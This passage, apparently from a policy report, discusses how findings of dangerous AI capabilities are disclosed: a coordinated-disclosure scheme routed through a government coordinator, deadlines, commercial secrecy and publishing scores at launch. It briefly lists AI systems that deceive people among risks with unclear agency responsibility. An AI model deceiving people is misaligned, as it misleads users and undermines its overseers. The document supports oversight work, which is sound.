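Details of attacks need a different approach, because some people need them urgently. The Canadian guidance would give developers the full findings so that they can fix the problem, share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as government institutes, and give the public a general description. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose a similar system for the US, based loosely on how security researchers report software flaws:

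1. A developer, government tester or independent researcher finds that a model has a dangerous capability.
2. They report it to a government coordinator.
3. The coordinator passes important reports to the agencies and companies that can defend against the danger.
4. These defenders get as much time as possible to act before the public learns of the capability.

This is targeted disclosure, but the recipients get the news because they can protect others. It may still fail if nobody acts on the reports. O'Brien and colleagues found that it was unclear which agencies were responsible for some risks, including AI systems that deceive people. They also found that people who find dangerous capabilities often have reasons not to report them. A small agency could also receive more reports than it can read.

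A deadline would stop the coordinator from keeping a problem quiet forever. Google's security researchers, for example, normally give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. But a deadline works less well for some AI results, because nobody can take back an open-weight model that helps people make biological weapons. Evaluators who find such a model may have to keep the details of their tests secret indefinitely, although they could still publish the fact that it failed.

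Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold scores once a model is on sale, because customers and rivals can then test it themselves. The Canadian guidance does not list commercial secrecy among the reasons for withholding information. A score published before launch can show rivals how far a developer has come, which may help them keep an agreement to slow down or encourage them to speed up. Launch day is therefore a reasonable time to publish most scores. Models that a developer uses only internally have no launch day. California's quarterly reports fill some of that gap, but only officials see them.

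The Canadian guidance and Inostroza and Pavan's theory seem to conflict on how much detail the public should get because they concern different readers. The guidance is for readers who need to judge whether a result is sound, while the theory is about readers who already trust the evaluator and worry about what others will do. AI evaluators have not yet earned that trust, and developers still choose many of the results that readers see. For now, a score with its margin of error and a clear account of what the evaluator withheld is probably more useful than a bare pass. An evaluator can publish a pass mark alongside the score if it sets the mark before the test, though companies will then see which models only just passed.
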